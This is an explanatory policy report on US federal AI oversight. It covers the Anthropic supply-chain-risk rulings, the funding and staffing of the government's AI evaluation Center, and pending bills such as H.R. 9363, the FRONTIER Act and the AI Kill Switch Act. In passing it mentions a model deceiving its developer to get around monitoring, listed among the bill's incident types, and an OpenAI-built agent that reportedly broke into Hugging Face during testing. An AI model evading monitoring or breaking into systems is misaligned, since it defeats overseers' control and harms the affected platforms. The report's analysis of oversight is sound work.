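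Lin rejected the claim that Trump's instruction to agencies violated the separation of powers, because Anthropic hadn't shown that he clearly lacked the constitutional authority to give it. She also said that the Pentagon may use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). But it gave more weight to the military's need to secure AI technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

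On 25 September the court upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out the reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, even if its intentions are good. The majority accepted that section 3252 may require a hostile motive because it refers to an adversary, but section 4713 covers "any person."

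The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no reasonable alternative to excluding Anthropic entirely, because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, costly and uncertain. On due process, it held that a chance to respond after the exclusion was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. On free speech, it found that the contract dispute caused the exclusion, since the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

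Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce," and would have limited it to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that a broader reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*,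 expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. No decision had been reported by early December, so only the designation under section 4713 remained in force, not the one under section 3252.

### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon, as a customer, reasonably doesn't want to build a model into its planning and then find out in a crisis that the supplier forbids a lawful use. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic told the department it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

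Ending the contract would also not have removed Claude from products that other contractors sell to the military, which is probably the best argument for using a special power. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum did not include this argument and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a broader argument that Michael made on CNBC in November. He said Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which makes Claude useless to many military suppliers. But the court record describes a narrower dispute, because by early 2026 Anthropic was still refusing only two uses.

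Anthropic's best evidence that the government did not fear sabotage is how the government behaved. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic high-level clearances while the same two restrictions were in force. It threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, planned to keep using the model for up to six months, and continued negotiating after the designation. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, which the NSA had reportedly begun to use.

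None of that settles what "manipulate" means in section 4713. The majority's reading fits the word taken alone but covers too much. National Law Review points out that a software company could become a supply chain risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. The majority's reading could also cover any frontier developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Those refusals are among the safeguards the Center tests, and a developer that strengthens them might now give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it.

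### How far the leverage reaches

The designation reaches other companies mainly through a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, which bars contractors from providing or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract." The clause plainly covers a contractor that writes targeting software with Claude, but it may not cover one whose payroll program runs on Claude. Some contractors will probably drop Anthropic altogether because of this uncertainty, which would bring about part of the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

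This indirect effect is much larger than the loss of the Pentagon's own business. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration.

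Other agencies can still buy from Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling doesn't bar the company's products from the government as a whole. Lin's ruling went against most of the agencies that had cut ties on Trump's instruction. But the head of any agency can use Section 4713, so another department could make its own designation if it made the required findings.

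The government has the most purchasing leverage over a developer that wants federal customers and has competitors ready to replace it. It has less when it needs the product, as the interest in Mythos shows. Each administration can also use this leverage for its own goals. An agency could make evaluations by the Center a condition of sale, but in the largest test of this leverage so far, the government used it to demand fewer restrictions on a model.

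A developer that sells only to the public can ignore all of this. Even a designated company can still release models, and the export license requirement, not the designation, interrupted the release of Fable 5. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion while the designation was still in force.

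## Funding and staffing the Center

Congress gives the Center about $10 million a year to test models from every developer. By comparison, the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $100 million a year. No statute sets the Center's budget or staff size, so both depend on what Congress writes each year and on how NIST and the White House carry it out.

### How money reaches the Center

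The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year it ends in. The Center's regular funding passes through four stages.

1. The president sends Congress a budget request, and NIST explains its own part in a long submission. The request has no legal force.
2. The appropriations committees of the House and Senate each write a bill for the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies. It gives NIST's research account a lump sum.
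3. The committees' reports, and the joint explanatory statement on the final bill, tell NIST how to divide the lump sum. The Center's share appears here.
4. The White House budget office releases the money, usually in installments.

NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million for the whole agency for fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary* reports that Congress provided $1.847 billion and rejected a proposed cut to research. Over a third of that total, however, was for local projects. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the explanatory statement, which sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of that for the Center, so the Center has no guaranteed minimum.

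Even that wording isn't binding. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had used part of a lump sum for years to treat disabled children in the Southwest, then ended the program. The Supreme Court held that judges couldn't review the decision, because what committees say about a lump sum doesn't legally bind the agency. NIST could likewise spend less than $10 million on the Center, but it has good reason to follow the committees, since they write its next budget.

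An executive order can't add to any of these sums. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials from spending or committing more than Congress has provided. An order that is "subject to the availability of appropriations," like the renaming order of September 2026, therefore directs agencies to do the work only as far as their existing funds allow.

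If a president ordered the Center to test ten more models a year, at a cost of $500,000 each in staff time and computing, the order would add $5 million of work a year without providing money for it. The Center could drop half of its other work, or NIST could take the money from another program in the same account. Another agency that wanted the tests could also pay for them under the Economy Act, which lets agencies buy services from each other.

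### The Technology Modernization Fund loan

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 so that agencies could replace old computer systems without waiting for the next appropriation. The General Services Administration runs the fund, and a board of federal technology officials chooses the projects. Agencies normally repay the money from later budgets.

GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced a combined $13.8 million for the energy and commerce departments. The Commerce Department's $10 million share was for the Center, according to CDO Magazine's *US Commerce Department to Receive $10 Mn from TMF* (2024). Congress had appropriated the same amount for the Center that year.

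Transformer calls the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) money a loan, but Representative Haley Stevens called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Either description could be roughly right, because the fund's board has sometimes let agencies repay only part of what they received. Stevens complained that AI safety needs a regular appropriation. She and Representative Jay Obernolte had asked for another $10 million in the previous budget round and didn't get it.

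| Fiscal year | Requested by the president | Appropriated for the Center | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing, because the request predates the Center | Up to $10 million | $10 million awarded in July 2024 |
| 2025 | About $48 million more for NIST's AI work, including the Center | $10 million | $4.3 million transferred to NIST, probably from this award |
| 2026 | $831.9 million for all of NIST | Up to $10 million | About $5 million, according to Transformer |
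| 2027 | $27 million for the Center | Nothing final by early December 2026 | No new loan announced |

Transformer put the Center's funding for 2026 at about $15 million by adding half of the loan, which it said was split across two years, to the appropriation:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

The official figures only partly support this. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows a transfer of $4.3 million from GSA "for IT modernization" in 2025 and none in 2026. If the rest of the loan arrived in 2026, the Center had $15.7 million. If it didn't, the Center may still have had money left over from earlier years, since NIST planned to spend about $70 million on AI in 2026, $14 million more than its new appropriation for AI. So the Center could plausibly have had $15 million to spend that year, but only $10 million of it came from an appropriation that Congress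 might repeat.

### The fiscal 2027 budget

The administration asked Congress to more than double the Center's funding for 2027. NIST counts the existing base as $11 million and requested another $16 million, the only program increase in its submission. It proposed cutting quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35%. The request suggests that the administration did not simply want a weak Center, although a few months later it gave the Center little role in the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6.

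About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would fund research and publishing evaluations of frontier models. NIST set a target of eight published reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. In June 2026, however, officials reportedly told the Center to pause its public reports, so the White House could decline to release reports even if Congress funds them.

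Salaries and benefits for new staff would take about $5.1 million of the first-year increase, research contracts $3 million, and equipment $1.8 million. NIST wants to create 34 positions, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in "cyber offense," but it budgets for only 25 full-time workers in the first year because filling the posts takes time.

The House Appropriations Committee reported *H.R. 8845* (2026) on 15 May. The bill provides $725 million for NIST research, excluding local projects, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). That is $119 million less than in 2026 but only $4 million less than the president requested. The House could therefore fund the Center's increase if it accepted nearly all the proposed cuts to other research. If it restored some of those programs within the same total, the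 Center would compete with them for money.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill on 12 November. It provides $81.1 billion for all the departments and agencies it covers, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that by mid-November the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not said whether or when it would meet to debate its bills. Any recommended sum for the Center would appear in the documents accompanying the House and Senate bills, and the two chambers still have to agree on a final bill.

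Congress had passed none of the regular 2027 appropriations bills when the fiscal year began. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) says that the stopgap law signed on 2 September runs to 11 December. Stopgap laws mostly continue the previous year's rate of spending, so for those 72 days the Center could expect roughly:

$10 million × 72 ÷ 365 ≈ $2 million

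NIST would be rash to hire 34 people based only on a budget request. *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* (Neenan, 2026) reports that another stopgap is possible. It would probably postpone the increase again. If Congress passed no funding bill, most of the Center's staff would have to stop work. The Antideficiency Act has an exception for emergencies involving human life or property, which might cover an urgent test of a dangerous model but not routine research.

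### The House ceiling on new authorizations

In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to establish the Center in statute. The bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, a sum Obernolte called "insufficient," according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure.

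Transformer gives another reason, saying that a procedural rule keeps bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. It reports that the rule stopped the amendments before members formally introduced them, which differs slightly from Roll Call's account. The House Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favored a higher sum but didn't want to "undermine future progress on the bill," which is consistent with such a ceiling. The House's standing rules don't seem to contain a general cap of this kind, so it may be an arrangement between party leaders and appropriators, who could relax it.

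If a law authorizes $100 million for a program and appropriators provide $20 million, the program's supporters will call the difference a cut, and appropriators understandably want to avoid that.

The bill meant to strengthen the Center would authorize $20 million, but an authorization doesn't provide any money, and this one could make it harder to fund the Center above that amount. House rules let a member object to an appropriation that exceeds the authorized amount, and the president's request for 2027 is $7 million higher. The House routinely waives such objections, so the risk is small.

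### The comparison with UK AISI

Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times the Center's funding and more than three times its staff. UK AISI has given its budget as £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.34 to the pound, roughly the average rate for the British fiscal year 2025–26.

| Measure of the Center's money | Amount | UK AISI's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
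| 2026 appropriation alone | $10 million | 8.8 |
| 2026 appropriation and half the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| 2027 request | $27 million | 3.3 |

The middle row matches Transformer's figure, but the top row is the better measure of what each government pays its institute regularly.

The staff comparison is harder to check because NIST's budget lists 93 positions for all its AI work in 2026 and doesn't separate out the Center's. UK AISI has said it employs more than 100 technical staff. If Transformer's ratio refers to technical staff, the Center has about 30, and the 34 positions NIST requested would roughly double its size.

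These ratios exaggerate the difference between the two governments' efforts. UK AISI's budget also pays for research grants to outside scientists, which the Center mostly doesn't offer. The Center can call on experts at the NSA and the nuclear weapons laboratories, which pay them from their own budgets. But those experts have other jobs, and the Center can't direct them.

### Pay and hiring

NIST's request budgets about $144,000 a year for an experienced AI scientist and $169,000 for a more senior one. The Federation of American Scientists paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says that AI companies frequently pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The cap was just under $200,000 in 2026, so a new PhD who joined the Center could be giving up an income of about $400,000, and a senior researcher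 about $1 million or more.

Shares in AI companies are another obstacle. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. A researcher who owns shares in a developer may have to sell them or stay away from tests of that developer's models.

Agencies have several ways around the ordinary hiring rules:

- **Pay bands.** NIST has run its own pay system since the 1980s, with broad bands that give managers more freedom over starting salaries.
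- **Direct hiring.** In December 2023, the Office of Personnel Management let agencies hire AI specialists without the usual ranking of applicants. This saves time but doesn't raise pay.
- **Critical position pay.** With White House approval, an agency can pay up to about $250,000 for a small number of posts that need exceptional expertise.
- **Borrowed staff.** Universities and many nonprofits can lend employees to an agency for up to two years at first, and can go on paying part or all of their salaries. AI companies can't use this program.

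None of these comes close to what a leading developer can offer a senior researcher. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee that the Center needs people to come for "tours of duty," according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A researcher may well accept lower pay for two years to do unusual work. But with such short tours, the Center regularly loses experienced people, and some of them may be testing the models of a company they hope to join.

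The Center has still recruited well for its size. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting models to do what their developers intend.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a new federally funded research and development center, a National AI Laboratory sponsored by the Commerce Department. A contractor would employ the staff, so federal pay and hiring rules would mostly not apply. Even the smaller version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, more than the Center's appropriation. Recent centers of this type took about 18 months to set up. The laboratory could add researchers and computing power, but like the Center, it would depend on Congress for money.

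Hiring probably constrained the Center more than funding did in 2025. NIST committed only $38 million of the $51 million that Congress had appropriated for its AI work that year, and it had the equivalent of 67 full-time workers for 81 positions. A government-wide hiring freeze was in force for much of the year. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the Center may have done better or worse, but they suggest that a larger appropriation would help only if NIST were allowed to hire.

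### The removal of Collin Burns

The Center chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which was then suing the government over the Pentagon's supply-chain designations. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced him.

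The concern about appointing Burns was legitimate, because he would oversee tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer, and from its competitors. But agencies usually handle such conflicts by having the official sell any shares and stay out of particular decisions. Disqualifying everyone who had worked for a developer would rule out many of the candidates who know frontier models best, and a rule against only former Anthropic staff would look more like a penalty for the company's politics.

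Removing Burns was easy because no statute creates the director's post, so the law sets no qualifications or term for it, and the White House didn't have to give Congress a reason. A statute wouldn't necessarily have protected him, though, since the president can also dismiss NIST's director, whose post Congress created and made subject to Senate confirmation.

The director's removal may also deter other people from joining the Center. Anyone considering a large pay cut to work there now has to wonder whether the White House will object to a former employer, and NIST can't remove that worry by offering another $20,000.

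### What more money would buy

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that with $20 million a year the Center could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more." That seems right. More staff could test several models at once, build more private benchmarks like PortBench, and repeat runs often enough to make results more reliable. The Center would also rely less on help from the companies it tests, such as the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised government testers in July.

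A bigger budget would not let the Center require anyone to consider its findings or give it a model. For example, more evaluators might have produced stronger evidence before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but the department could still have ignored that evidence.

Congress can also protect the Center by putting binding conditions on its funding in the text of an appropriations act. It could, for example, forbid NIST to spend the Center's money on staff who report to another office. The Center has a technical staff of perhaps 30, so losing three senior officials to the White House would weaken it more than it would a larger agency. So far, no appropriation prevents such moves.

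## Writing evaluation powers into statute

By early December 2026, Congress had neither established the Center by law nor required developers to submit models for testing, though several bills would do one or the other. H.R. 9363, which a House committee approved unanimously, would put the Center's voluntary work into statute for five years without giving the Center power over developers. Bills that would bind developers had made less progress, partly because the main one would also override state laws.

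Committee approval doesn't guarantee a floor vote. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte for a similar center at NIST, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved its own, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. Neither bill got one. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) reused the title in February 2026.

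### The choices a drafter faces

| Choice | Possible answers | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Where the body sits | NIST, another part of the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, Homeland Security | Companies trust NIST because it doesn't regulate them; the Energy Department has secure laboratories and nuclear expertise |
| Whether testing is voluntary | By agreement, or as a condition of release | A legal duty reaches developers that refuse, but they may cooperate less |
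| Which models the law covers | A computing threshold in the statute, or a definition that officials write later | A threshold is clear from the first day but goes out of date |
| Who sees the results | The developer, other agencies, Congress, the public | Publicity puts pressure on developers, but makes them share less |
| What follows a bad result | Nothing, a report, a required fix, a halt | Stronger consequences need better evidence and a way to appeal |
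| How much money | $20 million to $100 million a year in the House proposals of 2026 | A larger sum is harder to get through the House |
| When the law ends | A fixed date, or never | An end date makes Congress look again, but makes hiring harder as it approaches |

A statute's provisions on access, confidentiality and penalties depend on each other. An agency that relies on voluntary access needs to promise confidentiality, or developers won't sign agreements with it. If the agency can block a release, it can't easily keep its reasons secret, because the developer will want to challenge them and the public will want to know why the product isn't available. A drafter who combines the confidentiality clause from one kind of bill with the penalties from another will probably produce a law that doesn't work.

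### H.R. 9363, clause by clause

Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June with three other Republicans and one Democrat. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The approved text consists of the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) and three additions. According to the committee's record of the meeting, the additions cover standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models work, and trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

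The commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish the Center at NIST. After that, no secretary could abolish it or move it elsewhere without a new law. That protection is probably the most valuable thing in the bill. The bill wouldn't stop the secretary from lending the Center's senior staff to the White House.

The text needs another proofreading, although courts usually overlook the kind of errors it contains. The main section creates a "Center for AI Security and Innovation," but the entry for the table of contents replaces "Security" with "Standards," the word used in the Center's 2025 name. The same mismatch appears in the draft of 16 June, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). None of the three additions concerned it, so it presumably remained after the vote, although staff can still fix it. The substitute also calls NIST's director the "Under Secretary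 of Commerce for Standards and Innovation," while the title in existing law ends in "Technology."

#### The director

The secretary, acting through NIST's director, would have to appoint a qualified director for the Center within three months. The bill sets no term and doesn't limit the reasons for dismissal, so the White House could still remove a director after four days, as it did with Collin Burns.

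The director would gain a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This partly answers the complaint that nobody has to listen to the Center. But it wouldn't have helped in June 2026, when the commerce secretary restricted Anthropic's models by letter without any interagency review.

#### Voluntary agreements

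The director would have to set up a process for developers to enter a "voluntary agreement" for classified or unclassified evaluations. The listed risks are cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. NIST's existing statute mostly supports research into testing methods, so the provision would be a clearer instruction to test particular companies' models. It would also add nuclear threats to the risks named in the Center's mission.

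Companies in "foreign adversary" countries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) couldn't sign agreements, but the Center would still have to evaluate their models. The bill sets no minimum level of access and no consequence for refusing it, so an American developer could refuse to sign an agreement, or sign one and then offer the Center two days with a weakened model.

#### Covered systems

Within 180 days, the director would publish a definition of "covered artificial intelligence system," based on characteristics and capabilities "with national or economic security implications." The director would write it in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and CISA.

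The June draft used the term "covered frontier system" and didn't require this coordination. The new wording is broader, since an ordinary program that many banks use to set credit limits might have implications for economic security. Testing is voluntary, so the broader wording would matter a good deal only if a later Congress attached duties to the same definition.

The definition also affects who gets the bill's protections. A "covered entity" is one that can develop or evaluate a covered system, so until the director publishes the definition, nobody clearly qualifies. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the definition would be due on 18 June 2027. A careful lawyer might advise a developer to share nothing new under the act before then.

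#### Fifteen experts

The secretary could hire up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the usual hiring rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, about $290,000, which is well above the usual federal cap.

The limit applies to appointments "under this subsection," which also lets the secretary appoint the Center's ordinary staff. Read literally, it would cap experts and ordinary staff at 15 combined, about half the technical staff the Center probably already has. Congress surely didn't mean that, and NIST could still hire under its general powers, but replacing "subsection" with "paragraph" would remove the doubt. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to lift the cap on experts, then withdrew it, acknowledging that the right number wasn't yet clear.

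#### Confidentiality and the ban on regulatory use

Information that a covered entity gives the director would be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The Center could publish it only with the entity's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate a related activity of that entity.

This is stronger protection than a developer has now, especially against other agencies. Under the ban, a developer could tell the Center that a safeguard had failed without giving the Bureau of Industry and Security grounds for an export order.

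H.R. 9363 leaves open whether a test score counts as information that the developer "provided." The Center produces the score, but it needs the developer's model to do so. If the score counts, the Center would need consent to publish results on most unreleased American models. The bill also leaves open whether an agency could act on a fact that it learned elsewhere if the developer had also reported that fact to the Center. A 2002 law protecting information about critical infrastructure expressly leaves agencies free to obtain the same information independently. H.R. 9363 has no such provision, so a company might try to keep regulators from acting on damaging information by reporting it to the Center first.

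#### Publication and reports to Congress

Under this clause, the director "may" publish any evaluation, which leaves the choice to a technical official. But a director whom the secretary can remove at will is unlikely to publish against the White House's wishes, so the pause of June 2026 could happen again.

The annual report to two congressional committees is mandatory and would cover the Center's budget, its staffing gaps, how American AI systems compare with those of adversaries, and any new capabilities that might affect national security. If publication stopped, the committees would still receive an account of what the newest models can do, though not necessarily the results for each model.

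#### Powers, money and the end date

The section on the Center "does not confer upon the Director any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority." It also does not change the commerce secretary's export powers.

The bill authorizes $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. That level reportedly reflects a House ceiling. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on loan reimbursement, presumably for the loan the Center received in 2024.

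The whole section, including the confidentiality clause, would expire five years after enactment. If the president signed it on 20 December 2026, it would expire on 20 December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. Other trade secret laws would still apply, but the ban on regulatory use would end, so a regulator might use information in 2032 that a developer had shared about its weaknesses in 2030. A sentence preserving the protection for information already shared would solve this.

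### Bills that would bind developers

| Proposal | Body in charge | What developers would have to do | Money and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | The Center, at NIST | Nothing | $20 million a year, 2027–2032; no penalties |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | The Center and others | Report critical safety incidents; give outside verifiers access to company materials | $100 million a year for the Center, 2027–2029 |
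| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | A new under secretary of commerce | Publish safety plans, report incidents; the largest submit to licensed verifiers | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), July 2026 | Homeland Security | Keep the ability to shut systems down, report incidents, obey shutdown orders | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order |
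| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Energy Department | Take part in federal testing before release; hand over code and weights on request | At least $1 million a day |

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. The draft is nearly 270 pages long and also covers research computing, workforce surveys and the impersonation of officials, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They later split it up and moved most of its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act.

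#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Its duties grow with the size of the developer, measured over the previous three years:

- All frontier developers publish a report on each new model's abilities, limits and risks when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the government.
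- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending also write, publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending also submit to an independent verification organization, a private assessor that the government licenses.

Critical safety incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. These count whether or not anyone has been hurt. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could enforce the duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

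The verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The level is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $100 billion in damage:

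expected loss = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

If the model's expected benefits were worth $20 billion, it would pass. This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, but both numbers would be guesses, and the developer would have the best data on the benefits and a strong incentive to overestimate them. The people harmed by the attack may also not be the people who profit from the model.

The government could revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky. The verifier would keep its license if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. These rules should discourage lenient reports, but they also give verifiers a reason to list every conceivable flaw to protect themselves. Fathom, which promotes this approach to oversight, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite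 a law.

Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend coverage to it.

According to an automated summary by PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would also give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or limit models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk," a term the bill defines. The summary also lists civil penalties of up to $10 million for violating such an order. If the summary is accurate, the secretary would no longer need to stretch export law to reach domestic users.

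#### Shutdown orders

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year for an operator offering them to others. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

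The bill probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" that involve systems a company offers to others. The revenue test has a similar gap, because it uses the previous year's revenue, while a new model may be most dangerous in its first weeks. The fifteen-day reporting deadline is also long when an agent is still loose.

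#### Testing as a condition of release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, goes furthest on evaluation. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department testing program and give the department their code, training data and weights on request. They couldn't release a model until they had complied.

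Even this bill would not stop a developer from releasing a model that did badly in testing, because the ban applies only to developers that don't take part. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing models before setting permanent rules makes sense, because nobody yet knows which test scores should block a release. But for several years, the government might have test results showing that a model is dangerous and no new power to act on them before the model is released.

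### Standards or testing, and whether to leave NIST

Almost everyone involved wants to codify the Center, but they disagree about what it is for. At a House hearing in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called codification an "important part of the larger AI agenda," according to MeriTalk. He said the Center should focus on standards, which NIST is "really good at." Obernolte stressed evaluation, which he called essential to a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries. He also called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to start its own agency.

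Kratsios has a point about NIST's strengths. Companies adopt its standards because they helped write them, and good test methods help far more people than the Center could serve directly. But it's hard to write a sound standard for testing frontier models without testing some. In its own 2027 budget request, the administration proposes spending most of the Center's funding increase on rapid tests of models.

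H.R. 9363 is closer to Obernolte's view. It makes evaluation one of the Center's duties, while NIST's laboratories develop standards with the Center's support. But its ban on regulatory use limits the "toolbox." A bank regulator could use the Center's test methods, but couldn't use what a developer had told the Center about a model to regulate that developer.

The bill also allows, but does not require, the secretary to study whether to move the Center out of NIST, either to another Commerce Department agency or into an agency of its own. The secretary would have to send any such study to Congress. A separate agency could have its own budget line and a head who reports directly to the secretary. But it would lose NIST's long record of staying out of regulation, and it would need its own lawyers, accountants and recruiters, which would be hard to fund on $20 million a year. The bill does not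 provide for studying a move outside the department, such as to the Energy Department or the White House.

The FRONTIER Act would create a different arrangement. Under the June draft, verifiers would have sent their audits to the Center, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The July bill would instead send them to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The secretary would appoint this official, who would also write the rules. If both this bill and H.R. 9363 passed, the Commerce Department would have a center that tests models but can't regulate, and an under secretary who regulates but relies on private verifiers for assessments. Developers might well like that separation, because they could be candid with the Center. But the under secretary couldn't use what they told the Center against them, even if a verifier had missed the problem.

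### Too many committees

The House sends each bill to the committees responsible for its subject, and any of them can hold it up. As a single bill, the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills to avoid this. The Science Committee quickly passed the bills it received, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

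The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a secondary referral to Science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The shutdown bill went to Homeland Security. The question of what the government may do about a dangerous model is therefore split among three committees, and each bill would put a different official in charge.

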